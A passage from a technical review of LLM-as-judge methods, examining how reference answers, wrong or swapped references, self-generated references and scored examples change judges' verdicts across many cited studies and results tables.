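The random reference changed little, so the presence of a reference is not enough to change the judge's decisions. The wrong reference made judgments noticeably worse, and Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a slightly incorrect reference can be worse than none. When judges graded one answer at a time, the wrong reference led them to mark correct answers as incorrect.

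When a judge compares a correct response with a wrong one, the effect of a wrong reference should depend on which mistake the wrong response makes. If it makes the same mistake as the reference, as B did with the triangle, the judge will tend to choose it. If it makes a different mistake, neither response matches the reference's final answer, so neither gains much. The correct response may even keep an advantage, because an edited reference still shares many steps with it. A wrong reference should therefore reverse some verdicts and make others closer to guesses, but nobody has separated the two cases.

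The judges did not always follow wrong references. Most of the exceptions were reasoning errors, such as claiming that the reference and the response agreed when they didn't. GPT-4o was the only judge that sometimes identified the reference as wrong and overruled it, which is the behaviour that experiments with deliberately swapped references test for.

The gain from human references is probably somewhat overstated, because the annotators also worked from them. Their guidelines told them to grade only against the reference, and to grade as if it were correct even when they found an error in it. A judge with the same reference should agree with them more often, whether or not the reference is right. This could also explain part of the lead that human references have over verified GPT-4o answers. That lead is small compared with the margins of error (about 0.06 and 0.07).

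Expert references can also contain mistakes. In one published example, the question gives an appraised value of $550,750,000, but the reference answer uses $550,744,248.99. The difference is too small to change the result, but the annotators would have had to accept the reference even if the error had been larger.

### The judge's own answer as the reference

Verified references cost money, and each of the finance questions took about an hour to write and check. A cheaper substitute is to have the judge answer the question first and use its answer as the reference. This can help because a judge that reads a wrong answer before working out its own may be swayed by it, as GPT-4 was on the elementary maths problem in the MT-Bench paper.

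In the pairwise results above, using a judge's own answer as the reference raised the average κ from 0.64 to 0.76 on questions the judge had answered correctly, and lowered it from 0.19 to 0.12 on the others. For GPT-4o, the gain was 0.08 and the loss 0.14. If these figures combine roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, GPT-4o must answer correctly on about 64% of the pairs for the method to help overall. For Llama 3.3 70B, with a gain of 0.07 and a loss of 0.04, the threshold is about 36%. These thresholds are rough because the margins of error on the losses are around 0.08. All five judges did better overall in the pairwise task with their own answer than with no reference.

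*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on single answers, with 11 judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families. Each judge was given its own earlier answer as the reference and marked another model's answer as correct or incorrect. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges whose own accuracy was above 50%. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between datasets.

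They also measured the partial correlation between a judge's success at marking an answer and its success at answering the question itself, controlling for whether the marked answer was correct. With ordinary judging, this correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. With the judge's own answer as the reference, it rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

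Lin and colleagues present the stronger correlation as an advantage because it makes a model's accuracy at answering questions a good guide to how well it judges. But the correlation rises both when a model judges more accurately on questions it can answer and when it judges less accurately on questions it can't. The stronger correlation shows that the verdict depends more on the reference, as one would expect if the model is matching answers against it.

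A judge whose own answer is wrong can therefore penalize a correct response. Lin and colleagues name this risk and cite the accuracy threshold as support, but they do not report how often it happens. The closest pairwise measurement is the change in κ on questions that the judge got wrong. No single change is large compared with its margin of error, but κ fell for four of the five judges and was unchanged for the fifth, Phi-4.

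Lin and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with single-answer results split by what the judge knows. Judges tend to mark too many answers as correct. On MMLU Pro, the share they approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. A judge that approves too readily looks worst on hard questions, where most answers are wrong, even if its knowledge makes no difference.

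*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly found that when 12 judges rated single responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference, their ratings bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong in isolation. The pairwise task from *No Free Labels* avoids this problem because every pair contains exactly one correct answer and the judge can't approve both. Leniency alone therefore can't explain the large gap between questions the judge could and couldn't answer.

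When a judge compares its own response with another model's, a reference it wrote is likely to resemble its own response and so favour it. Krumdick and colleagues had judges grade one answer at a time and found that they were more likely to approve their own incorrect answers than other models' incorrect answers. The difference was particularly large when judges used a reference they had written or had no reference, and smaller when they used a human-written one. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers for free-form questions. It also found that models could judge accurately even when their own first answer had been wrong.

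### References for questions without a single right answer

Most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable answers, so a reference is only one example of a good answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such references still help judges, using 1,385 pairs of responses with human preference labels from five datasets that cover instruction following, conversation and summarisation. GPT-4o wrote the references by answering each instruction, and 11 open-weight judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters compared each pair in both orders. None of the references came with a score, which would itself have anchored the judges.

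Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same response as the human annotators. The table gives averages over the five datasets, for the 11 open-weight judges and for GPT-4o judging with references it wrote itself. LLMBar and HREF are earlier benchmarks whose prompts Shi and colleagues reused.

| Prompt | 11 judges, no reference | 11 judges, reference | GPT-4o, no reference | GPT-4o, reference |
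|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Shi and colleagues (RefEval) | 73.7% | 79.1% | 86.8% | 87.6% |
| Closeness to the reference only (RefMatch) | – | 77.7% | – | 84.6% |

Shi and colleagues report that open-weight judges gained 6.8 points with RefEval over the LLMBar prompt without a reference. The gain was 5.4 points over their own reference-free prompt, which is more similar to RefEval. Adding a reference to the older prompts, which give less guidance on how to use it, gained only about 2 points. RefEval instructs the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. Some of its gain may come from these instructions rather than from the information in the reference.

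The weaker judges tended to gain most from the reference answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral 7B and from 63.7% to 73.2% for Mistral Nemo, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly better without the reference (83.3% against 82.4%), although the paper claims a significant improvement for every model. The judges also agreed with each other more often, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%, as one would expect if they were all comparing the responses with the same text.

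A reference should help only if it adds something the judge lacks, and the results mostly fit this. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B reached 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from a weak 7-billion-parameter model and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. For the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the weak references added 2.1 points.

Shi and colleagues also tried better references on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse response is superficially appealing. An expert rewrote 23 of the GPT-4o references without seeing the responses, and GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five pairs. The researchers chose those 23 because GPT-4o had misjudged the corresponding pairs, so almost any change in its verdicts on them would raise its accuracy. Similar gains for GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B are more convincing, although these judges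 may share some of GPT-4o's errors.

### Training on reference-guided preferences

Shi and colleagues also used reference-guided choices to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained each model to imitate references that DeepSeek-V3 had written for 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about $40. Each model then wrote five new responses to every instruction and judged all ten pairs, with or without the reference. The responses with the best and worst average results became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response in each pair.

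They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 as the fixed opponent. The scores are:

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
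| Then DPO, ArmoRM reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the gain from DPO came without a reference in the judge's prompt. Adding the reference contributed another 2.3 to 5.6 points and brought the method level with ArmoRM, a reward model that must be trained on outside preference data. The smallest gain from the reference, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error.

Scores were lower overall when GPT-4o-mini replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the source of the references, but the reference-guided judge still led the reference-free one by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, the reference-free judge had barely improved on imitation. The lead is hard to interpret because it varies so much between the two benchmarks.

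GPT-4 models judged both benchmarks, so the scores show that the trained models moved towards what those judges prefer. The scores don't show whether people would prefer the new responses, or how much of the improvement comes from the models resembling DeepSeek-V3 more closely.

### Good answers that differ from the reference

If closeness to the reference raises a response's assessment, a good response that takes a different approach should lose to an equally good one that resembles the reference. Measuring this directly would require pairs of equally good responses, one similar to the reference and one not, judged with and without the reference. The *No Free Labels* pairs cannot provide this, because one response in each pair is always wrong. The paper's annotation guidelines would also hide some of the penalty for differing from the reference. Annotators had to mark an answer incorrect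 if its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference, even when its final answer was right, so a sound alternative derivation could fail with the annotators as well as with the judge.

The best available evidence for the penalty comes from RefMatch, a prompt that tells the judge to choose the response more similar to the reference in meaning and style. The 11 weaker judges scored 4 points higher with RefMatch than with no reference, so similarity to a GPT-4o answer predicts human preference better than their verdicts without a reference do. GPT-4o scored 2.2 points lower with RefMatch (84.6% against 86.8%), and 4 points lower on the HREF pairs (88.8% against 92.8%). A capable judge therefore loses some correct verdicts when it relies on similarity alone. RefEval, which keeps the other criteria, avoids the loss on average, although it also scored lower than the reference-free prompt on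 the HREF pairs (90.7%).

Using several references should reduce the penalty on good responses that differ from the reference, because a good response has more chances to resemble one of the references. Shi and colleagues had judges compare each pair several times, with a reference from a different leading model each time, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The small gain suggests the penalty is small on these datasets, though references from leading models may resemble one another too closely to cover the range of good answers.

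The training results are weaker evidence. Reference-guided judging helped both models considerably on coding and maths, but it helped Qwen less on creative tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that models need more post-training to use a reference well on open-ended tasks. Another explanation may be that one story is a poor guide to the quality of another.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares the two situations for judges that check one output at a time. On 500 items where a correct answer repeats the reference, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) was 0.919 when it had the reference and 0.645 when it had neither the reference nor the relevant background knowledge. The paper notes that part of this advantage is mechanical, because the judge only has to spot the repetition.

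On 310 summaries, where a reference is one of many acceptable texts, giving the judge a reference led it to flag more correct sentences as errors. The evidence for that increase is weak, with p = 0.133 under the more generous of two scoring methods and p = 0.047 under the stricter one. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. The harm is hard to reconcile with the gains in pairwise comparison that Shi and colleagues found on open-ended tasks, at least for weaker judges.

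A good answer can also lose marks for leaving something out. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters disagreed about 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. In nearly all of these cases (10.8% of answers), the humans accepted the answer and the judge rejected it. The paper gives the example of an answer that is factually consistent but underspecified. These figures measure the judge's strictness and don't isolate the effect of a reference, but an instruction to match a detailed reference could easily encourage the same error.

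### Similarity and the assessment route

The judge has to compare the responses with a reference before favouring either one, because a reference does not name a response as a stated verdict does. The natural explanation is therefore that the reference changes how the judge assesses the responses. The random references support this, since an irrelevant reference should have had more effect than it did if simply adding one pushed the verdict.

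Scores for single responses are stronger evidence, because the judge makes no choice between responses that the reference could sway. Shi and colleagues had the 11 open-weight judges score each response separately from 1 to 5, then counted the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. The reference raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%, a gain of 5.8 points, compared with 6.8 points for the corresponding pairwise prompts. The reference must have changed the scores of at least some individual responses, and those changes would account for most of a gain as large as the pairwise one. The comparison is approximate because the two formats use different prompts.

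LLM judges must also be using the content of the reference, such as whether a response reaches the same result, and not just its wording. Krumdick and colleagues tried choosing the response closer to the human reference by automatic measures of text similarity. The best of five embedding models, which represent texts as vectors and compare their directions, reached a κ of 0.35 on the pairs, and the best word-overlap measure reached 0.28. Every LLM judge did better with the same references. In the training experiment, rewarding word overlap with the reference produced weaker models than using rewards from a judge with no reference.

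It is less clear what the changed assessment measures. With a correct reference, a judge that learns the right answer and a judge that only checks for a match will reach the same verdict. When the reference is wrong, their assessments can differ. In the triangle example, the judge might assess the answer of 0 as correct, which is the assessment route. Or its assessment might still favour the answer of 3 while it outputs B because it was told in the prompt that the reference is always correct, which would be the direct route. GPT-4o's occasional overruling shows that a judge can keep its own assessment after reading a wrong reference, so the direct route is possible.

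## When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

In the finance experiment, GPT-4o sometimes identified a wrong reference and overruled it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges do this by replacing correct reference answers to short factual questions with wrong ones. Many judges then rejected an answer that plainly matched the reference in the prompt. The paper counts this as a failure, but a judge that rejects a false reference is also resisting an anchor, so whether it has failed depends on its task.

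### The swapped-reference experiment

Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, SciQ and PopQA, and 452 from FreshQA. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google, SciQ contains science exam questions, PopQA covers people and things of varying fame, and FreshQA includes questions about facts that change over time.

Each question has its original reference and a swapped one. GPT-4o wrote a candidate answer to agree with each, in full sentences. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon and the swapped one is Joyce John II. The judge sees one reference and one candidate at a time, which gives four combinations:

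| | Candidate names Buffon | Candidate names Joyce John II |
|---|---|---|
| Reference is Buffon | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference is Joyce John II | Incorrect | Correct |

Each entry is the verdict that Lee and colleagues treat as right. It depends only on whether the candidate answer matches the reference, so a true answer in the bottom row counts as incorrect.

In a random swap, the new reference is another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a person for a person. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" for a question about what Iceland is made up of, where the original answer is "volcanoes". The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the judges in the study accepted it as the answer. They also tried swaps that change the answer's type, so a "who" question might have "Paris" as its reference.

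The thirteen judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, three Llama models, and seven Qwen models, two of which were trained to reason at length before answering. All used a grading prompt that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark. The prompt defines a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the "gold target" and doesn't contradict it. The judge can also choose "not attempted".

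Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the labels in the table above, averaged over the two candidates. Lee and colleagues calculate it separately for the original references (ACCᵒ) and the swapped ones (ACCˢ), and call the difference the reference-polarity accuracy gap:

RPAG = ACCᵒ − ACCˢ

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0 points. One that ignores the reference and always grades by the true answer has a gap of 100 points, because it gets every swapped case wrong. A judge that grades every case correctly with the original references but rejects every answer when the reference is swapped has a gap of 50 points.

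The table shows four of the judges under random swaps, in percentages and percentage points.

| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, swapped | SciQ gap | NQ-Open gap | PopQA gap | FreshQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 28.9 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
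| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

All four judges are nearly perfect with the original references, but when a reference is correct, it is unclear whether a judge is following it or relying on its own knowledge.

The results for each combination of reference and candidate show that the judge isn't guessing, even though its accuracy with the swapped references is 50%. The next table gives these results for SciQ with the random swapped reference in the prompt. The last column is 100 minus the one before it, which is the accuracy if the right verdict is to accept the true answer and reject the false one.

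| Judge | Accepts the true answer | Accepts the answer matching the swapped reference | Accuracy, reference as standard | Accuracy, truth as standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 14.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 16.1 | 14.7 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9 | 30.3 | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9 | 47.1 | 35.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 25.4 | 94.4 | 84.5 | 15.5 |
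| GPT-5 | 8.2 | 98.8 | 95.3 | 4.7 |

(For the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, this breakdown gives an average slightly below the 85.2 reported elsewhere in the paper. The acceptance figures also assume that judges rarely chose "not attempted" for these candidates.)

When the reference is swapped, GPT-4o rejects both answers, the true one and the one that matches the swapped reference, about 86% of the time. The swapped reference makes it reject the true answer, which it nearly always accepts when the reference is the original, and its own knowledge apparently makes it reject the other. In effect, it requires an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Its accuracy is therefore about 50% whether we grade it against the original reference or the swapped one. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges disregard the swapped reference, but if GPT-4o did so, it would still accept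 the true answer.

Qwen-2.5-72B comes closer to the behaviour the paper describes. It accepts the true answer in more than three quarters of cases when the reference contradicts it, but also accepts nearly half of the false answers. GPT-5 almost always follows the reference, so it has the best accuracy in the table under one standard and the worst under the other.

None of these are pairwise judgments. If the judges had to choose between the two candidates, we expect GPT-5 would pick the one that matches the swapped reference and Qwen-2.5-72B would lean towards the true one. GPT-4o's choice is hard to predict because it rates both answers unacceptable.

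### Whether more capable judges do better

Lee and colleagues say that the vulnerability does not vanish with greater capacity, and they suggest that it reflects a more fundamental limitation of current LLM judges. Their evidence concerns parameter count, and it mostly shows that larger models are no less vulnerable. On SciQ, the gap under random swaps grows with size across the Qwen-2.5 models, from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. The gap is also larger for Qwen-3-30B than for Qwen-3-4B (49.3 against 44.3). Among the Llama-3.1 models, the larger one has a smaller gap (41.1 against 48.0).

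This pattern doesn't hold for capability more broadly. GPT-5, the most capable judge in the study, loses at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets under random swaps. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B loses 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the version without reasoning. Size also seems to matter more once a model reasons, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model loses 40.0 points on SciQ. That model accepts 92.7% of the answers that match the swapped reference and about 76% of the true answers that contradict the reference.

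We can't tell what produced the improvement. The two versions of Qwen-3-30B are separate releases with different training, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning. Writing out the reasoning is probably not enough, since prompting GPT-4o to do so widened its gap on SciQ.

GPT-5 is less reliable when the swap changes the type of answer. On NQ-Open, its accuracy falls from 89.3% to 77.2%, and the reasoning Qwen model's accuracy falls from 92.7% to 66.1%. These results are harder to interpret because accuracy is already lower with the original reference (GPT-5 scores 98.4% with the original reference when the type stays the same). Judges may sometimes choose "not attempted" for a candidate that answers "who" with a place, which counts as an error even though they have not accepted the answer. The drops are still too large to ignore, although few real references would be this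 mismatched.

### Evidence that the judge's own knowledge is the cause

A judge might fail with a swapped reference because it follows instructions badly in general. To test this, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly and, where its answer differed from the original reference, used that answer as the swapped reference. GPT-4o's answer differed on 327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions. With these swapped references, the gap on NQ-Open nearly vanished for the thirteen judges, which suggests that a changed reference causes little trouble when the judge agrees with it.

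This result doesn't quite support the paper's interpretation that judges put their own knowledge ahead of a conflicting reference. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, so a judge that always relied on its own knowledge should have been less accurate with the original reference than with the swapped one. Accuracy was nearly identical with both, so the judges must have followed references that contradicted their own answers.

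The likely reason is that the judge was unsure about these questions. Some of the disagreements are also slight. In one of the paper's examples, the original reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". The finance results fit this explanation, since GPT-4o judged well with a human reference even on questions it had answered incorrectly. Judges seem to defer to a reference when their own belief is weak and overrule it when they are confident it is wrong.

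A test with famous and obscure names supports this more directly. Lee and colleagues replaced the person named in a reference with one of the 50 most-viewed or 50 least-viewed people from PopQA, ranked by Wikipedia page views. A reference might become Elizabeth II in one version and Izumi Iimura in the other. All thirteen judges had a larger gap with the famous names on both NQ-Open and PopQA. The question and the true answer are the same in both versions, so the judge's knowledge of the answer can't explain the difference. The judge can more easily tell that a famous name is wrong, just as most of us would rule out Dwayne Johnson as the star of a film we hadn't seen more quickly than we would an actor we had never heard of.

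FreshQA labels each fact as never-changing, slow-changing or fast-changing. The gap was smaller for questions about fast-changing facts, where a model's knowledge is likely to be out of date or uncertain. This is a correlation, and fast-changing questions may differ from the others in ways besides the judge's confidence.

The researchers also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations under random swaps, chosen from cases where the judge was right with the standard prompt but wrong when asked to reason first. In all 50, the judge appealed to outside knowledge. For example, when the reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the judge noted that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan. Because the sample includes only cases that failed, it can't show how common such reasoning is in the rest.

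A conflict with the judge's knowledge is not enough to produce the large gaps. Plausible swaps all conflict with the judges' beliefs, because the researchers discarded any that a judge accepted, yet they produce smaller gaps than random swaps. On SciQ, GPT-4o's gap is 48.7 points with random swaps and 22.0 with plausible ones, and Llama-3.1-8B's falls from 48.0 to 9.2. GPT-4o accepts 60.5% of the candidates that match a plausible wrong reference, against 14.0% for a random one. For a large gap, the wrong reference also has to look implausible, either because the judge is more certain that it is wrong or because it no longer fits the question. Lee and colleagues suggest the second reason for type-changing swaps and for SciQ, where a random replacement often makes no sense, but their experiments don't separate the two.

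Judges' beliefs also affect their ratings in tasks without a reference. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that judges' beliefs distort their ratings of persuasion, and attribute 88% of the failures to ratings inflated by those beliefs. But judges can apparently set their beliefs aside in some settings. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), two judges, Kimi and DeepSeek, scored whether sentences were faithful to input data that was sometimes deliberately false. They did not penalise sentences they believed to be false any more than human annotators did. The judges in that study were clearly scoring agreement with a text, whereas "correct" in a grading prompt can mean either agreement with the reference or truth.

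### Following the reference or following the truth

The dispute is mainly about this ambiguity in the judge's task. If the task is to report whether a candidate matches the reference, GPT-5's verdicts are right and GPT-4o's are often wrong. If the task is to report whether the candidate is true, the misleading reference leads GPT-5 to accept a false answer 98.8% of the time, and a judge that rejects the same answer is correct.

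Lee and colleagues defend the first standard, arguing that a judge's job in reference-based question answering is to follow the evaluation instructions and assess candidates against the supplied reference, whatever the judge believes. They acknowledge that their swapped pairs can look implausible, but they made the conflicts artificial in order to control them. They also give practical reasons for wanting a judge to defer to the reference: facts change after a model's training ends, answers vary by region, and some datasets deliberately contain counterfactual answers.

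*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model has absorbed facts from new passages, so its judge has to treat the passage as the authority. The prompt tells the judge to rely solely on the reference and use no outside knowledge. The judge is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Lee and colleagues also tested. With Lee and colleagues' prompt, it accepted 90.8% of SciQ answers that matched a plausible swapped reference, but only 18.2% of those that matched a random one. A judge like this might be adequate for ordinary new facts but would be a poor choice for surprising ones. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also tells a judge checking a model's final answer, "Do not re-solve the question or challenge the reference."

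These prompts specify what the judge should do when the reference conflicts with its knowledge. The main prompt used by Lee and colleagues doesn't do so explicitly. It defines correctness by the gold target, which favours their reading, but never mentions that the target might be false. A judge given a reference that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy may reasonably suspect a mistake in the data. When the researchers told GPT-4o to evaluate only against the reference, even if it differed from the model's own knowledge, the gap shrank but remained large, so the prompt's ambiguity can explain only part of it.

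The defence is weaker where references are unreliable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert-written questions, and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference. Other questions in the benchmark had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue depends on an assumed maximum number of cycles. The reference uses 10⁷, so a model that chooses the equally standard 10⁶ is marked wrong. A judge that follows the reference repeats all of these errors, and GPT-5 would presumably repeat more of them than GPT-4o.

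*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers to open-ended questions. Reference-based labels marked these answers as incorrect, but annotators judged them factually correct. Judges given only the references assigned them average scores between 0.291 and 0.339, while judges given retrieved facts assigned between 0.645 and 0.780. Most of the errors came from answers that the reference did not cover. In 624 answers, reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, so the paper recommends trusting a match with the reference and looking for independent facts when there is no match.

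Lee and colleagues limit their claims to question answering, and the standard they defend, following the reference faithfully, would be a bad one for summaries. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the summary judge's balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the source article alone to 0.618 when a reference summary was added, apparently because the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported.

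Following the truth has a difficulty of its own, since all a judge can actually follow is what it believes. Suppose the reference is right with probability r, the judge's own answer is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the reference is the correct one are

r(1 − q) : q(1 − r)

The reference is more likely to be right than the judge's own answer whenever r is greater than q. With r = 0.84, roughly the rate for the physics questions, a judge that is right 60% of the time should favour the reference by about 3.5 to 1. A judge that is right 95% of the time should favour its own answer by about the same odds. The better policy therefore depends on the judge and the question, and a judge needs a good estimate of its own reliability to apply it.

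*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses both standards in its grading prompt, which tells the judge to check whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". If the reference is wrong, no answer can meet both conditions, so a judge that takes the instruction literally must reject every answer. GPT-4o mostly did this on SciQ, although its prompt contained no such instruction.

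Even the people checking a judge can find it hard to decide whether it should follow the reference or its own knowledge. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reviewed 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash and counted one as an error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference named an actor from the 2003 film. The candidate explained that the boy and girl in the story have no names. The judge ignored the reference and accepted this answer, which the paper concedes is hard to fault.

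Another option is to have the judge follow the reference and to check the references separately. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 the question, the answer key and several model responses, and asked it whether the question was valid. When a model flagged a question as invalid, it was right 98% of the time, and human experts reviewed its decisions. That figure doesn't measure how many bad references the model missed, and a model that shares the mistake in the answer key is unlikely to flag it.

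## Scores attached to references, examples and the answer under review

A reference answer can come with a score, like the 8 out of 10 in Ye and colleagues' template. The score helps if the judge uses it to place other responses above or below the reference, but does harm if the judge's scores drift towards it regardless of the response. Worked examples with scores and an earlier score for the answer under review carry the same risk. Nearly all the experiments on these anchors use pointwise judgments, so their effect on a choice between two responses is mostly inferred.

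### References worth one to five points

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) were using an LLM judge to score a financial advisory assistant when they found that adding one example of a 4-point response to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated responses. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they ran a controlled test on BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses) and FLASK (2,001 responses). Both benchmarks have human scores for every response and a 5-point reference answer for every instruction.

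Neither benchmark has reference answers for scores of 1 to 4, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated them. One model read the instruction and the rubric, then wrote an answer to fit the description of a given score, such as 2. The other checked whether the answer fitted, and if it didn't, they repeated the process. The two models alternated roles. The judge then read one response alongside one reference with its score, and gave the response a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

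The table shows how much a 5-point reference changed five judges' scores compared with a prompt without a reference. All the judges ran at temperature 0.

| Judge | BiGGen Bench, flip rate | BiGGen Bench, mean change in points | FLASK, flip rate | FLASK, mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 0.56 | 45.6% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 0.49 | 45.1% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 0.77 | 44.6% | 0.65 |
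| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 0.44 | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.4% | 0.41 | 48.6% | 0.62 |

(The mean change ignores direction and includes the scores that stayed the same.)

GPT-4o changed its score on 45.5% of the BiGGen Bench responses, compared with 16.5% to 23.6% when Li and colleagues only reordered the rubric or renamed its score levels. Many of the changes must have been corrections, because agreement with human scores rose. On both benchmarks, the 5-point reference gave the best or nearly the best rank correlation with human scores of any condition. Without a reference, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK. In a separate run with the 5-point reference and a majority vote over three scores, it was 0.60 and 0.63, although some of that gain may come from the vote.

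When a reference was worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give scores close to the reference's score. This assimilation looks like an error, because accurate 2-point and 4-point examples illustrate the same scale. A judge that used them only to understand the scale would give the same responses the same scores with either example. Li and colleagues show the drift in charts of the score distributions but don't quantify it.

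They recommend using a full-mark reference, which raised accuracy without drawing a disproportionate share of scores to 5. There may have been less room for scores to drift toward 5, since DeepSeek-V3 already gave a 5 to more than half of the responses without a reference. A complete answer also gives a judge more to use than one written to be mediocre.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the reference's text, because the text changes whenever the score does. Labelling the same text 3 in some prompts and 5 in others would separate them. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since only the two models checked them. If GPT-4.1's 2-point answer deserved a 3, a judge that saw it would have good reason to mark other responses down, and the result would look like a pull towards 2.

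Rank correlation also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Li and colleagues calculated it over responses to hundreds of different instructions, so it doesn't show whether the reference changed which of two responses to the same instruction scored higher.

### Scored examples from other questions

When a scored example comes from another question, the judge can't match its content against the response. Only the information about the scale can carry over, so these examples are a cleaner test of the score's effect.

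In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested prompts that include a scored example. They used RewardBench 2, where each of 1,753 queries comes with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and a query counted as correct only if the correct response scored strictly higher than the other three. The calibrated prompts put a "previously evaluated example" before the query, consisting of a different query, a response to it and the score out of 10 that GPT-5.4 had given that response in a single call.

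| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Correct response, same category | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Incorrect response, same category | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Response from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one call, every kind of example helped by 1 or 2 points, about the margin of error on each figure. With eight calls, the gains disappeared. An example from another category helped as much as a correct response from the same category, which Lail and Markham take to mean that the benefit comes from anchoring the scale, not from knowledge of the category. Adding an example to a prompt that already stated a criterion for each category lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 81.5% to 79.2% for GPT-5.4 mini.

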